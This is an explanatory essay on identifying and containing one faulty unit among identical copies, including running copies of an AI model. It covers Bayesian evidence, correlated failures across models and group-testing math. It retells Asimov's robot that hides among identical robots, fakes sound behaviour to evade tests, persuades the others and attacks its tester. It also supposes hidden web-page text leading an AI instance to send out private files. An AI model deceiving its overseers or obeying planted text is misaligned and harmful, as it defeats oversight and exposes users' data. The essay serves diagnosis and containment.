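# Containment and recall decisions when one of many identical copies is faulty

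## The problem, and an example with sixty-three robots

An operator who runs many identical things, such as cars from one production line or running copies of one AI model, sometimes learns that one of them is faulty without learning which one. Someone then has to decide what to do with the whole set, which is awkward because every measure aimed at the faulty one also affects the sound ones. Car makers, veterinary authorities and AI companies all face versions of this decision, under different names. A *unit*, or copy, is one member of a set made or run to the same design. A *batch* is the set of units that might share the fault, which the operator has to consider together. *Containment* is any measure that stops a faulty unit from doing or spreading harm, whether or not anyone has identified the unit.

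"Little Lost Robot", a story in Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), presents the problem in nearly pure form. First printed in *Astounding Science Fiction* in March 1947, it takes place on Hyper Base, a military research station among the asteroids. Asimov's robots obey three built-in laws in order of priority. The First Law forbids a robot to harm a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey orders, and the Third to protect itself. The First Law interfered with work at Hyper Base because technicians had to spend short, safe spells in weak gamma radiation, and the robots kept rushing in to drag them out, often wrecking their own brains. So the government had the manufacturer, U.S. Robots, build twelve robots with only the first half of the First Law, which forbids them to injure anyone but doesn't compel them to prevent an injury.

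One of the twelve, Nestor 10, pesters an overworked young physicist named Gerald Black, who tells it, with a string of insults, to go lose itself, and it obeys. A cargo ship at the base is carrying sixty-two ordinary robots of the same model to another destination, and when the staff count them again there are sixty-three. The staff can't identify the extra one by looking, because the manufacturer left serial numbers off the whole model to keep the modification secret, and Nestor 10 has been at the base for only a month and shows no wear. General Kallner, who runs the project, asks all sixty-three whether they have worked there, and they all deny it.

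Susan Calvin, the manufacturer's head psychologist for robots, hears the facts and proposes destroying all sixty-three. Peter Bogert, the company's mathematical director, objects that each robot costs thirty thousand dollars and wants to search for the faulty one first. The search takes up most of the rest of the story.

### Calvin's tests

Any test of this sort can go wrong in two ways: it can miss a faulty unit or flag a sound one. The test's *sensitivity* is the probability that it flags a unit that is faulty. A sound unit that the test flags as faulty is a *false positive*.

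Calvin first spends five hours interviewing the robots. She asks each one the same questions while a hidden recorder runs, hoping that the one with something to hide will sound different, but none does. Bogert then charts the recordings by wording and response time, and finds every variation within the normal range. He would like a finer analysis, but that would need computers and he fears a leak. Calvin wouldn't rely on one anyway. She will accept only a difference visible to the naked eye, and says that if all she had were a small irregularity in a graph, she would destroy the whole batch to be certain. Her reasoning is sound, because if a weak test picks out the wrong robot, the operator scraps a good unit and then releases the bad one with a clean record.

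The next test checks for the missing half of the law. A man sits in a chair, a weight drops towards him, and a force beam knocks it aside at the last moment. The robots watch from separate wooden cells, and photocells record how quickly each one covers the first five feet. An ordinary robot has to jump up, even after it has worked out that the man is safe. Nestor 10 can sit still, and Bogert hopes that surprise will at least make it late on the first drop. The staff drop the weight ten times, and all sixty-three robots spring forward each time, with normal timing curves. Nestor 10 has copied the others. Asimov's robots move as fast by choice as under compulsion, so the timings can't distinguish it from the rest. The test might have caught a modified robot that had no reason to hide, but a test that an imitator can pass is unreliable when the faulty copy is hiding.

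Calvin then makes the imitation seem fatal. She has high-tension cables laid between the robots and the chair and tells the robots that touching the cables means death, although a relay will cut the current. An ordinary robot puts a human life above its own, so it should still come to the rescue. Nestor 10 has no duty to rescue anyone and no order to move, so this time the Third Law should keep it in its seat. The weight drops once, and none of the robots move.

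She interviews them all again. The twenty-eighth gives her an explanation she has already heard twenty-seven times: a robot that dies on the way cannot save the man, and it will not be there to save somebody else later. One of the robots raised the idea while they were talking the night before, but the twenty-eighth does not know which one. Nestor 10 could not fake the response of a sound robot, so it had talked the others out of giving it. Taken at face value, the test now flags sixty-three robots, sixty-two of them false positives.

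Calvin demands that Kallner separate the robots. He says he has nowhere to put them. She again demands their destruction and threatens to make the affair public, and he threatens her with prison. Black then comes in to report fresh scratches on the lock of the ship's hold, made from the inside.

The test that finally works relies on a difference unrelated to the First Law. Technicians at the base taught the modified robots physics after they arrived, but the sixty-two in transit have not had this training. Calvin rejects Bogert's suggestion of catching Nestor 10 with a few quick questions about wavelengths, because the robot could plead ignorance and would then be on its guard. Instead, Bogert tells each robot, alone, that gamma rays will lie between it and a person in danger, that the rays would kill it instantly, and that if it detects them it may as well stay where it is. Staff then take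 each robot straight to a closed-off cell so that it can't talk to the others. Calvin herself sits in the chair as the person in danger. She has grouped on one side the robots that had seemed even slightly odd before, and has arranged for cameras to film every cell.

The rays are infrared, which is harmless heat. The ordinary robots can detect radiation but cannot tell one kind from another, so they believe the warning and stay seated. Nestor 10 recognises infrared and assumes that the other sixty-two do too, so it gets up to avoid standing out, and takes two steps before finding that no other robot has moved.

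Nestor 10 knew in both earlier tests what a sound robot would do, but in this one its extra knowledge misled it, and its attempt to blend in exposed it. Calvin explains afterwards that the robot did remember that the others could not identify the rays, but a fraction of a second too late. Had it remembered in time, it would have stayed seated and the test would have failed like the earlier two. She attributes the slip to vanity, which an operator cannot count on in a faulty unit.

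The most dangerous moment in the story comes when the robot is found. Nestor 10 attacks Calvin and forces her to the floor before Black floods the area with real gamma rays, which destroy the robot and leave her unhurt.

### Four options

Kallner, Calvin and Bogert are arguing over four options that any operator in their position has. They can leave the batch in service, which here means letting the ship sail, and nobody on the base defends that. They can put it in *quarantine*, which means keeping suspect units intact but out of use until somebody clears or condemns them. Kallner imposes this at once on the ship and on everyone at the base. They can search for the faulty unit. Or they can stop trying to tell the units apart and destroy them all. When the units have already reached users, this last option is a *recall*, which means taking them back, disabling them or correcting them. EU law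 uses the word in much the same way for AI. The European Commission's *Article 3* text of the Artificial Intelligence Act defines a recall as any measure that aims to return an AI system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use.

The options can be combined, but their order matters. An operator can hold a batch and search it, then destroy it if the search fails. The reverse order doesn't work, because nobody can clear a robot that has already been scrapped, and a ship that has left may not come back. Quarantine is therefore the natural first move, but the story shows its drawbacks well. The base stops work for about two weeks on a project that had taken more than eighty percent of the previous year's scientific research appropriations. The hold is not secure, as the scratched lock shows. And because Kallner keeps the robots together, the faulty one has time to influence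 the rest, so Calvin eventually worries about the other sixty-two as well.

The choice between the options depends on four facts: whether the fault is confined to one unit, how good the available tests are, what a sound unit is worth, and how much harm an escape would do. Calvin and Bogert agree on the first and both know the price of a robot. They disagree mainly about the harm. Bogert considers the modified robots essentially harmless and sees the danger as a public scandal that would hurt the company. Calvin describes how one could kill. It could let go of a heavy weight above a person, knowing it was quick enough to catch it, and then decide not to. The weakened law forbids letting go only if the robot means the weight to land, and it does not forbid failing to catch it. If she is right, one escape would be far worse than losing the whole batch, which is worth a little under two million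 dollars.

Calvin and Bogert also differ on the tests, and Calvin's position is more consistent than her colleagues acknowledge. She calls for destroying the robots whenever she has no test she trusts, and stops once she has one. Bogert never says how many failures would change his mind. How much a sound robot is worth depends a good deal on who is paying for it, and Bogert answers to the company's management, which would bear the loss. Calvin also accuses him of protecting his own promotion.

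The ending contains a second decision, about the eleven other modified robots. They are to be scrapped, although Bogert had questioned them and found them friendly, and none had hidden or attacked anyone. The sixty-two ordinary robots go on to their destination, two weeks late. The difference depends on whether a fault is local or shared. A *local fault* is present in one or a few units because of something that happened to them. A *shared fault* is in the common design, software or weights (the learned numbers that define an AI model), so every unit has it, even if it has not shown itself. Only Nestor 10 received Black's order and insults, but all twelve modified robots had the weakened law, and Bogert's own analysis had found that it made them less stable. The question for the ship's batch was therefore which robot to remove, while no search was needed among the twelve because they all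 had the defect.

### What the characters know

Asimov makes the search easier than it usually is. His characters know that exactly one robot in the batch is faulty, because the ship's count was sixty-two and is now sixty-three, so finding it clears all the others. An operator who does not know how many units are faulty learns much less from finding one. That unit can be removed, but the rest are at least as doubtful as before.

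They also have every unit in one place, on a base that nobody may leave. They know exactly which clause is missing, and they can question eleven other robots with the same fault. Real operators often start with a complaint about one unit, an uncertain cause, and a batch they have already sold or sent out.

The gap may be even wider for AI, because investigators may be unable to count the suspects, which Calvin could do. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household assistant in 2030 that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection and brings in models from other companies to help. Three months later federal agents arrive, because something in the group had been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents involved have long since shut down. Another had approved a routing under a build number that nobody will claim.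 Arbel and colleagues ask how many actors the story has, and whether the assistant and its copies count as one or as eighteen.

### One set of weights, many instances

The copies of an AI model are identical in a stricter sense than robots off a production line. To serve many users, an operator loads the same weights onto many processors. Hugging Face's *Inference Endpoints (dedicated) documentation* describes independent copies of the model on different GPUs (the chips that do the computing), each handling different requests, and AWS's *Data Parallelism (DP)* describes each replica as a full copy with identical weights. An *instance* is one running copy of the model with its own instructions, conversation, memory and tools. Instances differ in their context, the text that the model is working from: its instructions, the conversation so far, and whatever it has fetched from memory or from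 tools. The context grows as the instance works. *Memorix* (2026) describes how this happens in an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools. The model writes a call to a tool, the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. Two instances that began alike can therefore differ within minutes. By default neither can see the other, since this kind of memory is, as *Context Lake* (2026) puts it, "invisible to other concurrent agents".

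An instance is also distinct from the machine it runs on. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, distinguish the model, the physical instance (hardware running the model) and the virtual instance (the model as it takes part in one conversation). The virtual instance is the closest to an instance as defined above. Successive steps of one conversation may run on servers in different states, and a single GPU works on many conversations at once. Unplugging a server may therefore interrupt many normal conversations while the problematic one continues elsewhere.

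A fault in the weights is present in every instance, including those not yet started, so the remedy has to apply to the whole model. One such remedy is a *rollback*, which replaces the current version of software or weights with an earlier one. Rolling back weights means restoring an earlier *checkpoint*, a saved version of them. If the fault is only in one instance's context, the operator can remove it by deleting that context, unless the instance has already saved something that other instances will read. Nestor 10 does not fit this distinction between weights and context well. Its weakened First Law was built into its brain, and the nearest equivalent in an AI model would be in the weights, so the other sixty-two would have it too. Only Black's order and the physics lessons would be specific to one copy.

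## Is the fault in one copy or in all of them?

An operator who has just seen one unit fail usually doesn't know how it went wrong, as Asimov's characters do with Nestor 10, and has to infer from that failure what, if anything, is wrong with the others. If the operator wrongly assumes the fault is local, staff pull one unit and leave the defect running in all the rest, while wrongly assuming a shared fault takes many sound units out of service.

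### Causes, defects and the beta factor

Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, studied this problem in factory output in the 1920s. Measurements of any product vary a little even when the factory is running normally, and Shewhart called the sources of this steady variation *chance causes*. He called a source of additional variation, such as a broken tool or a bad load of raw material, an *assignable cause*. His control chart plots each measurement against limits, usually three standard deviations either side of the average, and staff look for an assignable cause when a point falls outside them. W. Edwards Deming, the statistician who did most to spread Shewhart's methods, renamed the two *common causes* and *special causes*. He warned managers against confusing them, because a manager may make a good process worse by adjusting it in response to ordinary variation, or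 leave a broken tool in place by dismissing its effects as ordinary.

These terms don't exactly match shared and local faults. A stable process that spoils one unit in fifty does so through common causes, yet most of its units are sound, and removing a spoiled one doesn't reduce defects in the next fifty. So with physical goods, the operator also has to consider a batch in which only some units are bad.

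American product liability law makes a similar distinction. A unit has a *manufacturing defect* if it departs from its intended design, even if the maker was careful. It has a *design defect* if the maker built it as intended but could have made it safer with a reasonable alternative design. Someone injured by a badly made ladder can show the defect by comparing it with another ladder of the same model. If the design is at fault, the other ladder has the same defect, so the injured person has to compare the ladder with a safer design that the maker could reasonably have used.

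Reliability engineers measure this distinction with the *beta factor*, which came into use in nuclear safety in the 1970s. It is the share of a unit's failures that also disable its redundant partners at the same time. If two backup pumps each fail on 1% of demands and their failures are independent, both fail together about once in 10,000 demands. With a beta factor of 0.1, a tenth of each pump's failures disable both, and the pair fails about eleven times in 10,000. A third identical pump would hardly help, because the common cause would disable it too.

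### What a run of clean trials is worth

After one failure, the natural next step is to try the other units. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the value of each clean result. Let $p_0$ be the probability of a shared fault before the trials, and $r$ the chance that a shared fault, if there is one, shows in a single trial. If the fault is local, the other units are sound and every trial of them comes out clean. After $n$ clean trials the probability of a shared fault is

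$$P(\text{shared} \mid n \text{ clean}) = \frac{p_0(1-r)^n}{p_0(1-r)^n + (1-p_0)}.$$

Suppose the operator starts with a 50% probability that the fault is shared, and a shared fault would show in 2% of trials. If all of Asimov's sixty-two other robots had the fault, testing each once would still produce no failures 28.6% of the time ($0.98^{62} = 0.286$). After 62 clean trials, the probability of a shared fault is still about 22%. It falls below 5% after 146 clean trials and to about 0.2% after 300.

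Both inputs are guesses, and the answer is sensitive to them:

| Starting probability | Chance of showing per trial | After 62 clean trials | After 300 clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 22% | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 72% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 47% | 35% |
| 0.9 | 0.2% | 89% | 83% |

If the fault appears only once in 500 trials, 300 clean trials barely change the operator's initial estimate. A second failure changes it a great deal. Suppose sound units show the same symptom for unrelated reasons once in 10,000 trials. In the first row, one failure among the other units would then be 200 times more likely under a shared fault than under a local one, and would raise the probability of a shared fault from 22% to about 98%.

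An operator who doesn't want to guess a starting probability can use the *rule of three*: if $n$ trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. This works because a failure rate of $p$ produces $n$ clean trials with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is 5% when $p$ is close to $3/n$, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Sixty-two clean trials give a bound of 4.8%, so they cannot rule out a fault that shows 2% of the time, while three hundred give a bound of 1%. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes three million clean trials, and even at that rate a popular AI model could produce several failures a day. A stricter version of the bound, which leaves 2.5% on each side instead of 5% on one, gives slightly higher figures. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives 1.8% for no failures in 200 trials,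 where the rule of three gives 1.5%.

All of this assumes that each trial is a new chance for the fault to show. Testing another robot provides one, but testing another copy of an AI model doesn't if the fault is in the weights, because every copy has the same weights. Testing sixty-two copies once each reveals no more about those weights than testing one copy sixty-two times, and if every test uses the same question, it reveals little about any other question. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, quantified this using 2.51 million answers that fifteen models gave to estimation questions. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of two answers by the same model, measured across questions, then $N$ answers to a question are equivalent to $N/(1+(N-1)\rho)$ independent ones. They found a correlation of 0.906, which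 makes thirty answers equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. An operator looking for an unknown fault in the weights should therefore vary the inputs and not worry much about how many copies are tested.

### What differs between copies of a model

Copies of a model can differ in more than their context. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, argue for comparing whole configurations, including the logic of the surrounding software. Copies can also differ in fine-tuning (further training that alters the weights), numerical precision, hardware and the random choice of words. Each of these can cause its own faults in a different set of copies.

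| What differs | A fault it can cause | Copies at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A wrong rule, or a missing limit | All that run with those instructions |
| Conversation | A user or a web page talks the model into something; an early mistake misleads later steps | That instance |
| Memory | A false or planted note keeps coming back | Every instance that reads the same store |
| Tools and surrounding software | Wrong results, or permissions that are too broad | All that use the tool or software |
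| Fine-tuning | New bad habits, or lost safeguards | All copies of the tuned version |
| Numerical precision | Rounding tips a close choice between two words | All that run at that precision |
| Hardware | A faulty chip corrupts the calculation | Whatever passes through that machine |
| Random sampling | An unlucky draw from a distribution that is mostly good | Any copy, now and then |

Most of these faults affect more than one copy but not all. For example, a bad line in one customer's instructions affects every instance that customer runs and no others. The operator then has to redefine the batch as the instances with those instructions, which may be much easier than checking each copy individually.

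Fortuna and Bertalanič found such a case in their own data. Some of their models had run with two versions of the prompt, and the answers within a run seemed to share errors that the question alone did not explain, with a correlation of up to 0.65 in one model. When they compared answers only within the same run, the correlation almost disappeared. An investigator who didn't know that the copies had shared a prompt version could have blamed the weights.

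Random sampling can make a fault in every copy look like a fault in one. A model picks each word by a weighted random draw, so copies with the same weights and the same context can give 49 good answers and one bad one. The copy that gave the bad answer is no different from the others. Shewhart would have called the source of this variation a chance cause. Because the fault is in the weights that all the copies share, replacing that copy leaves the failure rate at 2%.

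### Two copies, one mission

In August 2026, Bhardwaj and colleagues ran a large experiment to measure how often copies fail together. Their test system had two AI agents in a row. Agent A worked on a retail or financial task, such as order arithmetic, a refund policy, a transaction limit or a watchlist check, and handed its result to agent B. Program code scored each agent against fixed rules, so no model judged another. Agent A always ran Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. Agent B ran the same model in one arm, the smaller Ministral 8B from the same company in another, and Google's Gemma 3 12B in the third. Each arm had 6,000 missions.

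When both agents ran the same model, A failed on 39.4% of missions and B on 37.2%. If the failures had been independent, both agents would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%. At least one agent failed on 2,418 missions, and both failed on 2,177 of those, or 90.0%.

Both agents in the experiment had the same mission, and a hard mission can make both fail even if neither has a fault that the other lacks. The result therefore doesn't show that when one copy of a model fails, there is a 90% chance that the next copy is failing too.

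Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee worked out the mathematics in the 1980s for separately written computer programs, and Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies it to AI models that write and check software. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a copy fails on input $x$, and suppose that two copies fail independently once the input is fixed. Over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

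$$\mathbb{E}[\theta(X)^2] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\theta(X)]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\,\theta(X).$$

The variance term measures how much the inputs differ in difficulty. Suppose one input in ten is hard, with a 90% failure rate, and the rest have a 1% failure rate. A copy then fails 9.9% of the time overall. If one copy has just failed, a second copy will fail on the same input about 82% of the time, but its failure rate on a fresh input is still 9.9%.

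Fortuna and Bertalanič's data closely match this account. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model correlate at 0.906. With the question and the run held fixed, the remaining errors are practically uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.010 and +0.032 depending on the model. So until copies communicate, one copy's failure does not affect the others, and they fail together because the same questions are hard for all of them.

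B may also fail only because A handed it bad output. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested a separate layout in which two copies of Mistral Small worked on the same mission with no channel between them, and the copies' failures still overlapped by 83–85%. So the handoff is not the main explanation, although it may account for some of the 90%.

The other arms show how much of the overlap comes from the shared weights. With Gemma as agent B, both agents failed on 79.5% of the missions where at least one did, so most of the overlap remained even with different weights from a different company. The figure was lower with Ministral, 73.6%, even though it comes from the same company, because Ministral is weaker and often failed alone. On the log odds ratio, a measure that allows for different failure rates, the same-model pair scored 6.66, against 4.88 with Ministral and 4.67 with Gemma. The same-model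 score is clearly higher than the other two, but the difference between Ministral and Gemma is within the margin of error, and the preregistered prediction that overlap would fall in three steps failed.

Sharing weights does increase the overlap in failures, but the 90% figure can't be assumed to hold for other systems. The overlap was 29% when Grok 4.5, which failed on under 2% of missions, replaced agent A. The replacement models differed from Mistral Small in ability as well as in weights, and the experiment can't fully separate the two effects. All the failures were ordinary mistakes on business tasks, so the overlap might be quite different for a model that misbehaves under some rare condition.

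### Better models make more of the same mistakes

If different models fail on the same inputs, a shared fault can extend beyond the operator's own copies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models in its band from other developers. Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so the team used a measure that subtracts this expected agreement. The mistakes still grew more alike as accuracy rose. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend, even after allowing for shared companies and similar sizes. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice.

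Both results come from multiple-choice tests on models that are now old. A newer paper, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), compares AI judges, which are models that pick the better of two answers. The errors of leading judges from different companies correlate at 0.42, and those of judges within Google's Gemini family at 0.40. The errors of a leading judge and an open-weight one (a model whose weights anyone can download) correlate at only 0.07. So if an operator wants a second opinion from a model that makes different mistakes, a rival company's best model may be a poor choice.

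Copies of a single model show the trend too. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) had three copies of a model infer a teammate's hidden rules or conventions from its behaviour in a game. Each copy of GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32% of the time, and all three were wrong together 16% of the time. For Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, the figures were 11% and 9%, whereas independent errors would have made all three copies wrong in 0.15% of cases. When a given copy was wrong, the other two were also wrong about half the time for the weaker model and about four times in five for the stronger one. Most of the difference between the models' error rates came from mistakes that the three copies did not all share. A single failure by a strong model is therefore stronger evidence that its other copies will fail in the same situation, and an operator of such a model has reason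 to start well above 0.5 in the Bayesian calculation.

Sometimes copies share a fault because of something outside the model. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson. In the original, twenty-seven programmers separately wrote the same missile-launch program, and their programs tended to fail on the same inputs. This time AI coding agents wrote the programs, using many different models and three programming languages. Forty-eight programs passed the entry test and ran on a million random inputs. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Ron and colleagues traced many of these joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which would remain after fixing one program or retraining one model.

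Taking a majority vote among three of the programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 per million inputs to 131. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used twelve models and 224 programming problems. They found that voting gave 43–44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when one model had written all the versions.

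### Observations that separate the two

Giving another copy of an AI model the same input and seeing whether it fails is the most informative test, and one of the easiest. Car makers can't do this, because no two cars have exactly the same history. But "the same input" can mean several things, and the order of the replays matters.

Investigators should first replay the whole context, including the recorded tool results, several times on the original setup to estimate the failure rate. If the model fails on only 2% of replays, then by the rule of three, each later test needs about 150 replays without a failure before it is good evidence of a lower rate. Investigators should next replay the same context on another machine. If the failure disappears there, the likely causes are the hardware and the software that serves the model.

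A failure on the second machine could come from the weights or from the context, because the other copy received the whole context, including any planted instruction or false memory. The investigators remove the memory, then the tool results, then the earlier conversation, and finally swap in standard instructions, testing after each change. If the failure stops when an item is removed, that item is at least part of the cause, and the batch becomes every instance that has it. If the model fails on the request with nothing else in its context, the fault is in the weights or in the request.

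The investigators can tell those apart by trying the same request on an earlier checkpoint and on an unrelated model. If the earlier checkpoint doesn't have the fault, later training probably introduced it, and a rollback is worth considering. If the unrelated model fails in the same way, the request may be ambiguous, as the missile-launch specification was, or just hard for current models.

A failure can occur in one copy but come from a weakness that all the copies share. Suppose hidden text on a web page causes one instance to send out private files. Deleting that instance's context ends the incident, but any other copy that opens the page is likely to send out files too, because the weakness the text exploits is in the weights. The operator has to remove the affected instance and also treat every copy as vulnerable.

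Someone also has to decide whether each replay counts as a failure, and another copy of the same model may not be a reliable judge. Ghanem proposes comparing how often the judge misses the model's own errors with how often it misses errors that somebody else planted. If it misses the model's own errors more often, the judge and the model share blind spots, and its finding that a replay was free of errors deserves less weight.

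When replay is impossible, investigators must rely on the pattern of failures. The same symptom in units with different histories, owners and locations suggests a shared fault, especially if the reports begin soon after an update that all of them received. Reports from a single production shift, customer or server suggest a narrower cause. After only one failure there is no pattern yet, so the best evidence is the failed unit. For an AI instance, this means its full context, which investigators need to save before anyone shuts the instance down.

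## Finding one faulty unit by testing

Once the evidence points to a local fault, the operator has to find the faulty unit. This is easiest when the unit behaves the same whether or not it is being tested, as a cracked pump does. A unit that imitates sound ones needs other methods. If a batch of 63 has exactly one faulty unit and the test never errs, testing the units one at a time takes about 32 tests on average and at most 62, because if the first 62 pass, the last one must be faulty.

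### Halving the batch

Some tests cover several units at once. In an old string of Christmas lights wired in series, one dead bulb darkens the whole string, so switching it on checks every bulb, much as one job run across many servers checks all of them. Sobel and Groll (1959), in *Group Testing to Eliminate Efficiently All Defectives in a Binomial Sample*, applied group tests to industrial products and introduced the idea of splitting the suspects repeatedly. Suppose the units are numbered 1 to 63 and the faulty one is number 40:

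| Test | Units tested | Result | Suspects left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–32 | Clean | 33–63 |
| 2 | 33–48 | Fault | 33–48 |
| 3 | 33–40 | Fault | 33–40 |
| 4 | 33–36 | Clean | 37–40 |
| 5 | 37–38 | Clean | 39–40 |
| 6 | 39 | Clean | 40 |

A clean result narrows the search as much as a fault does, because the faulty unit must then be among the suspects left out of the test. Six tests are always enough for 63 suspects, since $2^6 = 64$. Five are not, because five yes-or-no results have only 32 possible combinations. Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019), in *Group Testing*, call this limit the counting bound. Doubling the batch adds one test, so twenty tests can find one faulty unit among a million.

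In the table, each test has to wait for the result of the one before. An operator in a hurry can run all six at once by writing the unit numbers in six-digit binary and making one group for each digit position, containing every unit with a 1 in that position. If unit 40 (101000) is faulty, only the groups for the first and third digits show a fault. Writing a 1 for each group that shows a fault and a 0 for each that doesn't gives the faulty unit's number. This works only if a single unit is faulty. If units 40 and 5 (000101) are both faulty, the result is 101101, which wrongly identifies unit 45.

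Step-by-step halving works even when the number of faulty units is unknown. The operator tests the whole batch and, if it fails, keeps halving it until one faulty unit is found, then removes that unit and tests all the others together. If they pass, that single test clears them all. If they fail, the halving starts again. Finding each faulty unit in a batch of $n$ takes about $\log_2 n$ tests. Halving loses its advantage when faults are common. Aldridge and colleagues cite a proof that once 36.9% of the units are faulty, no scheme that is certain to find them all can use fewer tests than checking every unit individually.

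### Dorfman's pools

Group testing began as a way to screen people for disease. In 1943 the US Public Health Service and the Selective Service System were testing every drafted man's blood for syphilis. Dorfman (1943), in *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations*, proposed mixing blood from several men and testing the mixture. A negative result would clear all of them with one test, and after a positive result the laboratory would test each man's blood separately.

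The cost is easy to derive. Suppose each unit is faulty with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the pools have $k$ units each. Every pool needs one test. All $k$ units are sound with probability $(1-p)^k$, so with probability $1-(1-p)^k$ the pool is positive and needs $k$ more tests. That makes $1 + k[1-(1-p)^k]$ expected tests per pool, and dividing by $k$ gives the expected number of tests per unit:

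$$\frac{1}{k} + 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Small pools save little, because there are so many of them to test, while large ones too often turn out positive. With $p$ = 1% the best size is 11, and the cost is $0.091 + 0.105 = 0.196$ tests per unit, a saving of about 80%. Dorfman's table shows how quickly the saving shrinks:

| Fault rate | Best pool size | Tests per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 5 | 0.43 |
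| 10% | 4 | 0.59 |
| 20% | 3 | 0.82 |
| 30% | 3 | 0.99 |

When the fault rate $p$ is small, $1-(1-p)^k$ is close to $kp$, so the expected number of tests per unit is about $1/k + kp$. This is lowest when the pool size $k$ is $1/\sqrt{p}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{p}$. *Pooled testing and its applications in the COVID-19 pandemic* (Aldridge and Ellis, 2021) gives the same approximation and reports that pooling reduces the number of tests only when the fault rate is below roughly 30%.

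More elaborate schemes need fewer tests. *A strategy for finding people infected with SARS-CoV-2* (2020) describes one that uses 0.12 tests per person at a prevalence of 1%, with groups of 35. By the counting bound, no error-free scheme can average less than about 0.08. But Dorfman's scheme needs only two rounds of testing, which matters when results are slow. For the batch of sixty-three, eight pools of seven or eight units would find the faulty one in at most 16 tests. Halving needs ten fewer tests, but the operator has to wait for results six times instead of twice. Aldridge and colleagues say that Dorfman's scheme was the most widely used form of pooling in the Covid-19 pandemic partly because it needs only two rounds. The University of Cambridge, for example, pooled students by social bubble, typically about eight at a time.

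According to Dorfman, pooling saves work only when the fault is rare and testing a group is easier than testing its members separately. An investigator who reads the logs of ten AI instances one after another saves no work by calling them a pool, but one alarm on a network connection that all ten share can cover the whole group. All sixty-three robots faced Calvin's falling weight together, but the staff had to time each robot separately, so this was not a group test either.

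A group test may hide the fault. Dorfman noted that syphilis suited pooling because the blood test still worked on very dilute samples, but dilution can make other faults undetectable. He considered chemicals in which a small impurity is acceptable. A pool of ten samples shows only their average impurity, so one sample at the legal limit, mixed with nine pure ones, reads as a tenth of the limit. The laboratory therefore has to retest every pool that reads above a tenth of the limit. This works if ordinary samples are far purer than the limit, but otherwise nearly every pool needs retesting. Group tests may also miss faults that appear only under load. Ten power supplies connected in parallel share the current, so a weak one may pass in the group but fail when it has to carry the full load.

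### Tests that make mistakes

Dorfman explicitly left test errors out of his calculation. To see their effect, suppose the operator tests all sixty-three units individually, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. On average, the faulty unit produces 0.9 alarms and the sixty-two sound ones produce $62 \times 0.01 = 0.62$, so about 59% of alarms are true ($0.9/1.52$). This percentage is the test's *predictive value*, and it depends heavily on how rare the fault is. With one faulty unit among 10,000, the same test gives about a hundred false alarms, and fewer than 1% of alarms are true.

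An operator who knows that exactly one unit is faulty can improve on 59% by looking at all the results together. If only one unit sets off an alarm, there is about a 93% chance that it is the faulty one, because otherwise the test must have both missed the faulty unit and flagged a sound one. If two units set off alarms, one of them is almost certainly faulty, but each has only about a 50% chance of being the faulty one. About one time in nineteen, no unit sets off an alarm.

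Errors matter more when halving, because one wrong result sends the search into the wrong half and wastes every later test. If group tests are as accurate as individual ones, a result is right 90% of the time when the faulty unit is in the tested half and 99% of the time when it isn't, or 94.5% on average. The probability of getting six right results in a row is then only 71%. The operator should at least retest the last remaining unit before scrapping it. Noisy binary search is a more thorough remedy. It keeps a probability for every unit and updates it after each test instead of eliminating half the batch. *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing via Noisy Binary Search* (2021) extends this method to several faulty units and finds that the number of tests is close to the minimum under some conditions.

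With Dorfman's pools, a faulty unit must test positive twice. If both tests have 90% sensitivity and err independently, the scheme catches only 81% of faulty units. But with a 1% fault rate and pools of 11, it flags about one sound unit in a thousand, compared with one in a hundred when each unit is tested once on its own. The share of flagged units that are faulty rises from 48% to 90%. The choice depends on whether a missed fault is worse than a scrapped sound unit. These figures also assume that pooling doesn't change the tests' accuracy, and *Is Group Testing Ready for Prime-time in Disease Identification?* (2020) warns that error rates may vary with group size.

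### Repeating a test

Repeating an unreliable test helps a great deal if its errors are independent. A test that misses a faulty unit 10% of the time misses it twice in a row only 1% of the time. In the batch of sixty-three, a second alarm from the same unit raises the probability that it is faulty from 59% to 99%.

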